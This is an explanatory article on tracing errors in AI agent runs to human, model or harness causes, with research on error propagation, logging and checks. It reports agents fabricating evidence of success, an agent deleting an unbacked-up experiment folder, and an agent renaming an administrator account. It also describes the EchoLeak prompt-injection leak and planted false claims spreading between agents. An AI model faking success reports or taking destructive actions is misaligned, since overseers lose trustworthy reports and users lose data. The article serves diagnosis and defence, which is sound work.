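# Diagnosing Error Chains in AI Agent Workflows: Telling Human Mistakes from Model Mistakes

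## Agents, the people who direct them, and the kinds of error

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. People use agents to write software, operate websites and make purchases. Each step builds on the ones before it, so an early misreading can affect everything that follows, and people may not notice a wrong result until many steps after its cause. Diagnosing an error chain means tracing the wrong result back to where the error entered and establishing whether it came from a person, the model, or the software that connects them. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the step responsible. The source of the error determines what to repair, since rewriting an instruction won't fix a broken tool and a better model won't make a manager read reports before approving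 them.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or send a letter. The ordinary software that lets it do such things is called the harness. The harness builds the model's input, runs the tools the model calls, tracks progress and ends the work. Engineers shorten this to "agent = model + harness". According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, the formula spread in early 2026 through a series of articles from the software company LangChain.

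Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four things a harness must provide while a task is under way: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that reach the outside world; some management of what enters and leaves the model's input (its context); and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Context management matters most for diagnosis. Because space in the input is limited, a harness may shorten or drop older material, so a page the agent opened at step 3 may be missing from its input at step 30. An investigator therefore needs to know what was in the model's input when it made a choice, which can be much less than everything it had opened by then.

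A step is one turn of the loop: the model's written reasoning, the action it takes and the result that comes back. A run, or trajectory, is the full ordered record of the steps on one task, from the instruction to the end. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write it as a sequence

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, a_{T−1}, o_T, x_T

in which each x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, each a is an action and each o is the result that the agent observes. The agent observes only part of the state, so its account of events can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent whose last message is "Your flight has been booked". The outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

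The brief is the instruction, limits and permissions that people give the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a complete task specification with four parts: a condition that defines success, rules that must hold throughout, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. Everyday requests usually leave out most of this. For example, "Tidy up the shared folder" gives only a rough idea of success, so the agent has to guess the other three parts.

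Larger jobs often go to several agents, which requires handoffs. A handoff is the passing of a task, message or result from one agent or person to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of its developer documentation, describes a customer-support application with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. To pass a customer on, the model calls a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". By default the receiving agent gets the entire conversation, although developers can filter it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes another arrangement, in which a main agent stays responsible for the final answer and calls specialists as helpers. Anthropic's research feature resembles this. In the company's description, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a lead agent plans the work and creates other agents that search in parallel, each with its own context, and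 condense their findings for the lead agent. Condensing saves space but loses detail, and the lead agent cannot check a fact that the summary left out.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never cause a failure because the system overwrites the wrong value or never uses it.

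One run that Wang, Wen and colleagues analyse contains a fault, an error and a failure. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was using the company chat through an administrator's account, renamed that account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and waited. The fault was the decision to rename the account when searching the directory would have been enough. The error was the agent's false assumption, carried from turn to turn, that it had asked Alex. The failure came when the run ended after 81 turns of waiting, with nothing copied.

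The word "adjudged" in that definition implies that somebody has to judge where the cause lies, and the answer depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. Avižienis and colleagues explain that when one component fails, its failure is an external fault for the next component that relies on it. A wrong date in an agent's message is therefore a failure of that agent and an external fault for the next one. An investigator could also trace the cause further back, treating a vague instruction as the manager's failure and the manager's rushed training as somebody else's. The chain has no natural beginning, so the investigator has to choose where to stop.

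People can disagree about whether a system has failed. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system can do exactly what its specification requires and still be unacceptable to its users, because the specification left something out or rested on an unwarranted assumption. Sometimes people recognise the failure only from its consequences. They also observe that system failures often involve several coexisting faults, which makes it hard to blame a single cause.

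The first mistake in a run is the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time. The decisive step is the one that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. These can be different steps, because an early mistake may stay recoverable until a later action makes it permanent. The symptom is the point where the failure becomes visible.

### Where people enter a run

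An agent works alone for stretches, but people shape a run at six points.

- Somebody writes the brief, and may leave out a limit or a date that seemed too obvious to mention.
- Somebody grants access to files, accounts and tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, count access beyond what the task needs among the causes of incidents.
- Somebody answers the agent's questions, if it stops to ask any.
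- Somebody approves actions that the harness holds back for permission, such as a payment or a deletion.
- Somebody reviews the result and accepts it or sends it back.
- Somebody writes the test or the expected answer that decides whether the run counts as a success.

Investigators can easily overlook the last of these, because the test's author may have no contact with the agent or its user. Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the test checks only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model when a strong model fails every one of many attempts.

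How many of these points a run has depends on how someone set up the agent. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents by how much the agent did on its own. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each of the agent's contributions. At high autonomy, the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes what the agent has done, and does so less often. The same model can therefore fail differently on the same task in two offices, because a person had the chance to intervene in only one of them.

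Before the run began, other people had trained the model, built the harness and written the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every use of an agent. Ezell and colleagues class these people's decisions as system factors. A flawed decision of this kind can affect thousands of runs, whereas a careless approval usually damages only one.

### Human errors, model faults and everything else

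A human judgement error is a person's decision, at any of the six points, that was wrong given what they knew or should have checked. A model reasoning fault is a wrong inference or choice by the model when it had sufficient information. In the strict vocabulary of dependable computing, both are faults. Both definitions depend on the information available, not on the outcome. The psychologist James Reason, whose 2013 book on error is reviewed in *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), makes the same distinction with a golf example: a sliced shot that bounces off a tree onto the green is still a bad shot. Similarly, an agent that guesses a date correctly has reasoned no better than one that guesses wrong.

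The hard cases fall between the two definitions, where an instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice on which the result depends. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for "a concise summary", which is open to interpretation, with a request for a summary of three sentences. Every brief leaves something open, though. Wang, Wen and colleagues needed a rule for classifying failed runs because annotators in a pilot had disagreed without one. They attribute a failure to the specification only if the brief was defective at the outset and the agent could not have known. The rule is workable, but it favours the person who wrote the brief, because a vague instruction counts as the agent's error whenever the agent could have found the missing fact. Someone who holds managers responsible for giving clear instructions could defend a different rule.

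Their scheme also divides model reasoning faults into three kinds. In a fabrication, the agent asserts something it never observed. In an integration fault, it misreads or drops an observation that was in its input. In a decision fault, it chooses wrongly despite having adequate information.

Many failures occur without a human judgement error during the run or a fault in the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the harness does not pass on all the error messages. A tool may be at fault, as when a limit on database requests stops a support agent from looking up a customer's orders and the customer gets generic advice. The environment may be the source, as when a web page contains false content or hidden instructions planted by an attacker. A fact the receiver needs can be lost in a handoff. The harness can also write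 the answer itself. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found 26 in which a content filter had halted the coordinating agent and the harness had then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so there was no bad reasoning to find behind it.

Psychologist James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* divides human error more finely, by whether the actions went as intended. If the plan was sound but the actions did not follow it, the error is a slip, as when a physician writes 5 milligrams for 0.5, or a lapse, as when a nurse forgets the time and gives a dose late. If the actions followed the plan but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. Mistakes can be rule-based, as when a physician adjusts a dose with the wrong formula, or knowledge-based, as when a junior doctor does not know that patients with kidney disease need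 an adjusted dose. Mistakes are harder to detect than slips and lapses because everything appears to go to plan.

The distinction between a bad plan and bad execution applies fairly well to agents. Ezell and colleagues make a similar distinction, sorting agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. A coding agent that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose a riskier card form when a safer one is available, or choose well but leave out the error handling. They add that these labels describe observable flaws and don't imply a human-like mind. Reason writes that when something needed for correct performance is missing, people default to a response that is frequent, familiar and appropriate to the context. This general rule probably applies to agents too, because their models learned from what people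 write.

The mechanism behind human slips does not seem to carry over to models. People slip when worry or distraction captures their attention during a routine, as when Reason put cat food in the teapot because a noisy cat was demanding dinner. Nothing suggests that models err this way. Their nearest equivalent to a lapse is often a software fault in which the harness has dropped part of the history. Intention is also harder to establish in a model. A person can report what they meant to do. A model's written reasoning looks like such a report, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always faithfully reflect the process that produced the action, so a sound written plan does not prove that a bad action was a slip.

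### An invented example: the invoices

In an invented case, a manager tells an agent on 12 May to "close the invoices from last quarter". The firm's financial year begins in February, so its last quarter ran from February to April. The agent opens the accounting system at step 1 and lists the open invoices at step 2. At step 3 it opens a help page that gives the dates of the firm's quarters. At step 4 it selects the invoices from January to March, the last calendar quarter, and marks them for closing. It then passes the list to a correspondence agent, with a note that these are last quarter's invoices. The correspondence agent writes to the customers on the list that their accounts for the quarter are final.

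The harness holds the closings and the letters until the manager approves a summary: "Last quarter's invoices ready to close. Customer letters ready to send." The summary gives no dates, and the manager approves it. A week later, a customer asks why a January invoice that is still in dispute is final, and the firm's accountant finds that April's invoices are open.

Four people investigate. They agree on the failure (the firm closed the wrong invoices and wrote to the wrong customers) and on the error (a date range of January to March instead of February to April). They disagree about the fault. The accountant blames the brief, because "last quarter" needs dates in a firm with unusual quarters. The manager blames the agent that chose the invoices, which had opened a page with the right dates one step earlier. The engineer who maintains the system blames the handoff, because the note to the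 correspondence agent said only "last quarter" and included no dates to check. An outside auditor blames the approval, because the summary left out the one fact that would have exposed the problem and the manager accepted it without asking questions. Each of them can point to something that happened in the run, and a change at any of those points might have stopped the letters.

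## How one wrong step spreads through a run

One wrong step can spoil a long run because later steps build on it without checking it. The four people investigating the invoices agree that the agent chose the wrong dates at step 4. The harm came from later steps that would have been reasonable if the dates had been right. The correspondence agent wrote proper letters to the customers on its list, and the manager approved a summary that matched the work.

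### From a belief to an action

The spread usually starts with an unchecked belief. In the invoice case, the agent took "last quarter" to mean January to March. At that point the error existed only in the agent's reasoning, and checking the help page again would have corrected it. The agent then used the dates to build a list. When a model rereads its own list or plan, it can't distinguish a guess from a fact it looked up unless the source is noted. The handoff left out the dates, which made the error even harder to catch. After the letters went out, correcting the belief could no longer fix the result.

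In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues traced the paths errors took through 95 failed runs. The most common path led from a belief in an agent's working notes to a message to another agent, and then to an action. The median path had five recorded links. Wang and colleagues also warn that a summary can change a stored fact from "not checked" to "verified" without leaving any sign of the change.

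*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent running on GPT-5 that had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, the agent ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked, so it wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to a repository that wasn't there.

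Some actions cannot be reversed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task and the run counted as solved, so the score did not reflect the weeks of lost computation.

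### The arithmetic of long runs

Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that each step has a 99% chance of being right, and that no step affects another. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to ask how many steps a model can complete with a given probability of success. If p is the accuracy per step and s is the success rate wanted, the number of steps is

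H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a run's chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, less than one percentage point higher, that takes 693 steps, about ten times as many.

The formula assumes that steps are independent and that every error is fatal. Neither is true of agents, which sometimes repair their errors and which make errors in clusters. A simple model with two states, correct and wrong, shows what the clustering does. Let an agent err on 5% of the steps that follow a correct step and on 60% of the steps that follow a wrong one. If w is the share of wrong steps in the long run, then

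w = 0.05(1 − w) + 0.60w

and w = 0.05/0.45, or about 11%. That is more than twice the 5% that someone would expect from watching the agent while everything was going well. Once the agent errs, it stays wrong for 2.5 steps on average (1/0.40). Of every ten wrong steps in its log, about four begin a new error and six continue an old one.

Clustering also concentrates errors in fewer runs, which makes those runs much worse. If 11% of steps were wrong independently of each other, only about 9% of 20-step runs would contain no error. In the two-state model, which has the same long-run error rate, 36% of runs that start well stay error-free for 20 steps (0.95²⁰).

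The invented percentages are close to measured ones. Rahman and colleagues compared each step's label with the previous step's. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% and 58.1% of the time, or about 11 to 14 times as often. In the same equation, these rates give long-run shares of wrong steps of about 5% and 11%.

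Successive errors in a run don't prove that one caused the next. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, and an agent that keeps working in the wrong folder may be marked wrong at every step without making a new decision. Wang and colleagues raise the problem of task difficulty and cite better evidence from repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In those runs, one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls was associated with a 22.7-percentage-point rise in the chance that the next call would also depart from it.

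### Early errors and late symptoms

Three studies from the second half of 2026 followed errors through large numbers of recorded runs.

| Study | Runs | Agents and models | Who labelled the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, July 2026 | 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 command-line tasks | Seven models, each in three harnesses: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B | Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels; two people checked and settled them |
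| Rahman and colleagues, September 2026 | 2,518 runs: 1,851 in computer use, 565 in software engineering, 102 in bioinformatics | Models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, in several harnesses | Two people marked the first mistake; model judges sorted mistakes by type |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | 95 failed runs, mostly answering questions | Six multi-agent systems, chiefly Magentic-One and CaptainAgent | Claude, following a written protocol |

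Labs have since released stronger models, so the rates may already be too pessimistic. The order of events will probably stay accurate for longer, because it recurs across models and harnesses.

In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median run lasted 27 steps. The run became unrecoverable, meaning only that the agent never recovered afterward, at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. Within individual runs, the median window between the decisive error and the unrecoverable point was a single step, which left less time for rescue than the gap between steps 7 and 12 suggests, although 44% of runs allowed three or more steps. Wang and colleagues also place the median origin early, less than a fifth of the way through the run.

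In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, the final step was correct on its own. An investigator who works backward from the last step may therefore check many steps before finding anything odd.

Odd steps are often consequences of earlier mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all the mistakes in that study, but only 35% of them were fresh errors, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. The share of mistakes that were fresh fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. These percentages are rough because models made the classifications, and two model judges agreed only moderately well.

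A small mistaken belief can lead to a string of bad commands. In one run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent received an error that "sudo", a program for running commands with extra rights, could not be found. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, although that did not follow from the error, and eventually created the folder somewhere else. Unchecked assumptions of this kind caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other category. Missing knowledge caused 24.0%.

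Agents rarely catch such errors without help. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake. They never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and noticed it without an error message in only about one in seven. The researchers call these figures directional because they come from smaller samples. Results also varied widely by type of work. Software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests caught what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved the task only 19% of the time. Most of the runs involved computer use, so 30.5% is a poor estimate of how often a coding agent with good tests will solve the task after a mistake.

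The missing information was often already in the run. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in 68 of their 95 failed runs (72%) before the failure appeared. In 41 of the 68, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on, as when a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. These two groups account for 88% of the runs with evidence. The invoice agent would belong with the 41, because the right dates were on a page it had just opened.

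But the sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents use such evidence and succeed. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs. Error signals appeared at almost the same rate in both (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of the failed runs. Some of the difference may come from the signals themselves, since easier problems probably produce clearer messages.

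Most agents keep working after the point of no return, and only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon afterwards. In 24% of them, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. Agents fabricated evidence of success in 26% of failed runs, usually at or after the point of no return, so a faked result near the end of a log is more likely a consequence of the failure than its cause.

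A failed run doesn't always have a single origin. Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of the failed runs they examined, the failure built up gradually and no single step was decisive. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs.

### Errors in a model's own history

A wrong step can affect later ones even when they don't use its result. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried did the first addition almost perfectly, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

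To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after a clean history but were still less accurate after one with errors. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and argue that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of errors with another error.

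Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Training that rewards success may have weakened the tendency to continue the pattern. These models also worked out each turn without using their earlier answers, but a real agent sometimes has to use them. Asking the other models to check their own work helped only partly.

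Later studies suggest that earlier errors still affect a model's answers, though less uniformly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports the correlation between a model's usual accuracy on a problem and its accuracy after it has seen wrong earlier answers. With two wrong answers in the model's own previous turns, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A low correlation means that the model may fail problems it normally gets right once its context contains errors.

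In a cruder version of the problem, small models repeat a tool call that has just failed. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), 83% of the effect comes from the text of the call being in the history, whatever the result was. Deleting the failed call and retrying does not help, because this restores the exact input that led to the call. The input has to change in some other way.

On realistic work, wrong intermediate results seem to matter more than imitation. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on 68 data-analysis sessions of about 33 requests each, where later requests depended on filters, definitions and results from earlier ones. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a session and the last. In the largest group of long-range errors, the agent handled the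 current request correctly but started from a wrong earlier result. Some of the drop must have another cause, because requests to undo or combine earlier choices are harder and can only come after those choices. The agents also took fewer steps per request as a session went on, which left less room for checking.

### From one agent to another

A second agent can repeat the first agent's error and make it look confirmed, though it could also act as a check, as builders of multi-agent systems often hope. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied this by planting one false claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted another agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated the claim or depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

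In tests of six multi-agent frameworks, a planted claim reached every agent in five of them, including some agents assigned to review the work. The claim spread one agent at a time in chains, but in frameworks with a coordinator it spread to all the agents once the coordinator adopted it. A claim planted with the coordinator reached every agent, while one planted with a single worker reached about 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

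Their model of the spread treats each colleague who already holds the claim as one more chance to pass it on. If each has a probability β of persuading an agent in a given round, then k such colleagues persuade it with probability

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In a network where all the agents talk to each other, the fitted value of β was 0.37. At that value, three agents that hold the claim would persuade a fourth 75% of the time. The fourth agent appears to have three sources in agreement, although all three rely on the same notice. Xie and colleagues call it "false consensus" when the share of agents holding a false claim passes a threshold and stays above it.

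Errors in standing instructions are unusually powerful because developers expect agents to obey those instructions. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages, it reached the final product in fewer than 12% of runs in almost every setting. When they presented the claim as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The source's apparent authority matters at least as much as repetition, so errors from a manager's brief or a coordinating agent deserve close attention.

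Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B answered factual questions in turn. In chains of three, the score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But every agent in these chains saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The correspondence agent in the invoice case had neither the manager's request nor the help page. It never saw the dates, so it could not have improved on them.

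A handoff can change the task itself. In 10 of the 95 runs studied by Wang and colleagues, all from CaptainAgent, the managing agent gave its team of specialists a garbled or different version of the question, so they worked on the wrong problem. Extra reviewers inside the team don't help much, because they check the answer against the altered question.

A group seems more likely to survive a bad message if an intact copy of the fact exists elsewhere. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues damaged messages between agents across 29,000 runs in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), cited by Wang and colleagues. Teams with a flat structure still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed about 3%. The correct information could reach agents in flat teams by another route. But in experiments by Xie and colleagues, open communication also let a planted false claim spread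 within about three messages. The claim was present from the start, and no agent had a correct version to compare it with.

### Checks that would have reached the error

For each of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged which kinds of check would have detected the error and could have acted on the part of the system it affected. Several kinds could qualify for the same run. The last column applies each kind of check to the invented invoice case.

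| Check | Share of failed runs | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 74% | Compares the help page with the chosen dates |
| A task contract settled before the start | 67% | States the dates of the quarter |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | Looks up the quarter again before closing anything |
| A rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | No help, since the run never stalled |
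| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | Reveals that January to March has no source |
| Human review | 33% | Works if the summary includes the dates |
| Tests | 21% | Compare the selected dates with the firm's calendar |
| A saved checkpoint | 1% | Raises no alarm |

Recorded sources were the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other check, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have stopped many fabrications. Checkpoints are more useful when something else detects the error. In that case, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. It would not have been enough in 56 runs, because the error was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, and the agent would have restarted with it still in place.

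The percentages are Claude's judgements from reading the logs. Nobody reran these tasks with the checks in place, and the estimates assume that each check works as intended. Real judges are much weaker than the ideal one in the table, and even strong models identify the first mistake in fewer than a third of long software and computer-use runs. Checking a run while it is still going is even harder. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and say whether each had already passed the point of no return. It caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was given the task's main requirements. For errors that consisted of ignoring a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. It very rarely gave warning before the point of no return. The improvement supports using a written task contract, since a monitor can't detect a broken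 requirement that it wasn't given.

Agents also catch explicit errors more often than plausible wrong values such as January to March. Wang and colleagues cite *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values.

### Preventing mistakes and recovering from them

A team with limited time can try to make first mistakes rarer or try to make recovery likelier. Let q be the chance of a first mistake at each step, N the number of steps and r the chance of recovery after a mistake. The chance of success is

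(1 − q)ᴺ + r[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

With a mistake rate q of 2% per step, 30 steps and the measured recovery rate of 30.5%, about 55% of runs contain no mistake and another 14% recover from one, so 68% succeed. Either doubling the recovery rate to 61% or halving the mistake rate to 1% raises success to 82%.

Whether prevention or recovery helps more depends on the length of the run. For runs of 100 steps, the success rate starts at 40%. Doubling the chance of recovery raises it to 66%, while halving the mistake rate raises it to only 56%, because most runs of that length will still contain a mistake. For runs of 10 steps, halving the mistake rate helps slightly more. The calculation assumes that each run has one chance of recovery, regardless of length, and that every failure begins with an identifiable mistake, which isn't true of the gradual failures described earlier.

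Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts took a median of 12, so a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis. Overcoming an error may also help an agent recover from similar errors later in the run. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered unaided from 76.0% of later errors of a type they had already overcome, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. However, agents that overcame the first error may simply have had easier tasks.

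An error can persist after it is noticed. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a problem was flagged, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically, the agent's new plan changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Clearing everything can also do harm. When Xu and colleagues reset the working environment partway through a session, results improved slightly in sessions that were going badly but fell sharply in those going well.

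The best evidence on how to correct an agent comes from a study of newer models, *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers froze 319 runs in which Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna had entered a wrong value in a planning grid, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from different versions of the written history. With the history left alone, the models filled in 50% of the remaining entries correctly. A note that named the error and gave the right value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong value in the grid, the share fell to 44%.

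Both edits put the correct value in front of the model, so a model that only copied what it saw should have benefited from either. Models may instead use the history to work out what remains to be done, in which case they would have no reason to revisit an entry that is already correct there. A second experiment fits this explanation. When a database write had not taken effect, a false success message cut completed tasks from 45% to 28%, compared with an accurate failure message. When the write had taken effect, the success message was true and raised completion from 38% to 49%. The researchers repeated this experiment on eight models, including Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found clear evidence in six that the effect of a success message depended on whether it was true.

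Such mismatches also arise when researchers don't introduce them. In the runs that supplied the frozen grids, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, and 393 of those still held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The firm with the wrong invoices should therefore tell the agent which invoices it closed and which customers received letters. Correcting only the dates in the agent's notes would leave the January invoice closed and give the agent no reason to reopen it.

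## What to record while the agent works

Each of the four people investigating the invoices needs a different record. The accountant, who blames the brief, needs the exact words the manager typed. The manager needs proof that the help page was still in the agent's input at step 4. The engineer needs the note that went to the correspondence agent, and the auditor needs a copy of the screen where the manager clicked "approve". A log of only the agent's actions would provide very little of this evidence.

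Human judgement errors and model reasoning faults both depend on the information available at the time, so a log has to preserve what was available to people as well as to the model. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a party's epistemic position as the information the party had, or could reasonably be expected to have, and the harms that a reasonably informed person in the same role would have foreseen. The standard is objective so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor documentation. A log can supply the information, but somebody still has to judge what a reasonable person would have done with it.

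### The machine's side

In their August 2025 proposal for analysing agent incidents, Ezell and colleagues started from possible causes and identified the information needed to confirm or rule out each one. They ask for activity logs, system documentation, details of the tools and, in serious cases, access to the system itself. The activity log should record the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsers in the harness, because a fault can occur in any of them.

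Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why such records are needed. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant would reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Public advisories explained what happened, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email as the assistant received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and output, and the change logs for Copilot's defences to find out.

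The record should include the exact versions of the model and the harness, along with settings such as the temperature (which controls how much the output varies) and any random seed. The model's name alone is not enough, because developers update models without renaming them. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company later wrote that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. If the log lists only "GPT-4o", an investigator can't tell whether a run used the model from before or after the update.

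The log has to include the full input the model received at every step, because the harness may have shortened the history. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept full transcripts of three sessions in which one scientist and a team of Claude Code agents ran experiments at a synchrotron, a large X-ray source. In the second session, the lead agent had a smaller context window, and the harness compacted its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the other sessions. The specialist agents had to correct many of the lead agent's statements about their programs, and the researchers suspect the compaction caused these errors.

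The log should include any error messages and the raw tool results, before the harness trims them. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the state of the tool before, during and after each use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The agent's record can miss relevant events from outside the run. For example, screenshots from a browsing agent may not show that the user agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

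Investigators need snapshots of the environment because a setting can be correct in the log but have no effect. In the third X-ray session, the lead agent confirmed a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, but the scientist noticed in a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. One of the agents then found and corrected the faulty code. Snapshots also let an investigator restart a run from the middle.

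Each fact the agent relies on should be linked to the step it came from or marked as having no source, as with the invoice agent's range of January to March. An investigator can then spot a guess without interpreting the agent's reasoning.

### The human side

Records of what people did are usually easier to lose than records of what the agent did. A manager who edits a brief in place destroys the version the agent worked from, so the log should keep every version with its time and author. It should also record the agent's permissions at each action, since somebody may widen them during a run. It should include the agent's questions even when nobody replied, because an unanswered question about dates would shift much of the responsibility for a wrong guess to the people who didn't answer.

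The essential record of an approval is what the approver saw. Ezell and colleagues include user prompts and the accounts that users gave the agent, but their table matching information to causes has no entry for approvals. The log should hold an exact copy of the screen, the action that the approval released, any further material the approver could open and whether they opened it, and the time between display and decision. A very short interval, such as four seconds for forty letters, proves that the approver did not read them, but a long one does not prove that they did, because they may have been away from the screen.

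Because the X-ray transcripts included the human's messages, Luthra and colleagues could identify which participant introduced each corrected error, which one noticed it and which one fixed it. The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and inaccurate estimates. The scientist gave the wrong data folder, supplied a value off by a factor of ten, and once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on disk. If the log had recorded only the agents' side, an investigator could have blamed a model for analyzing the wrong folder.

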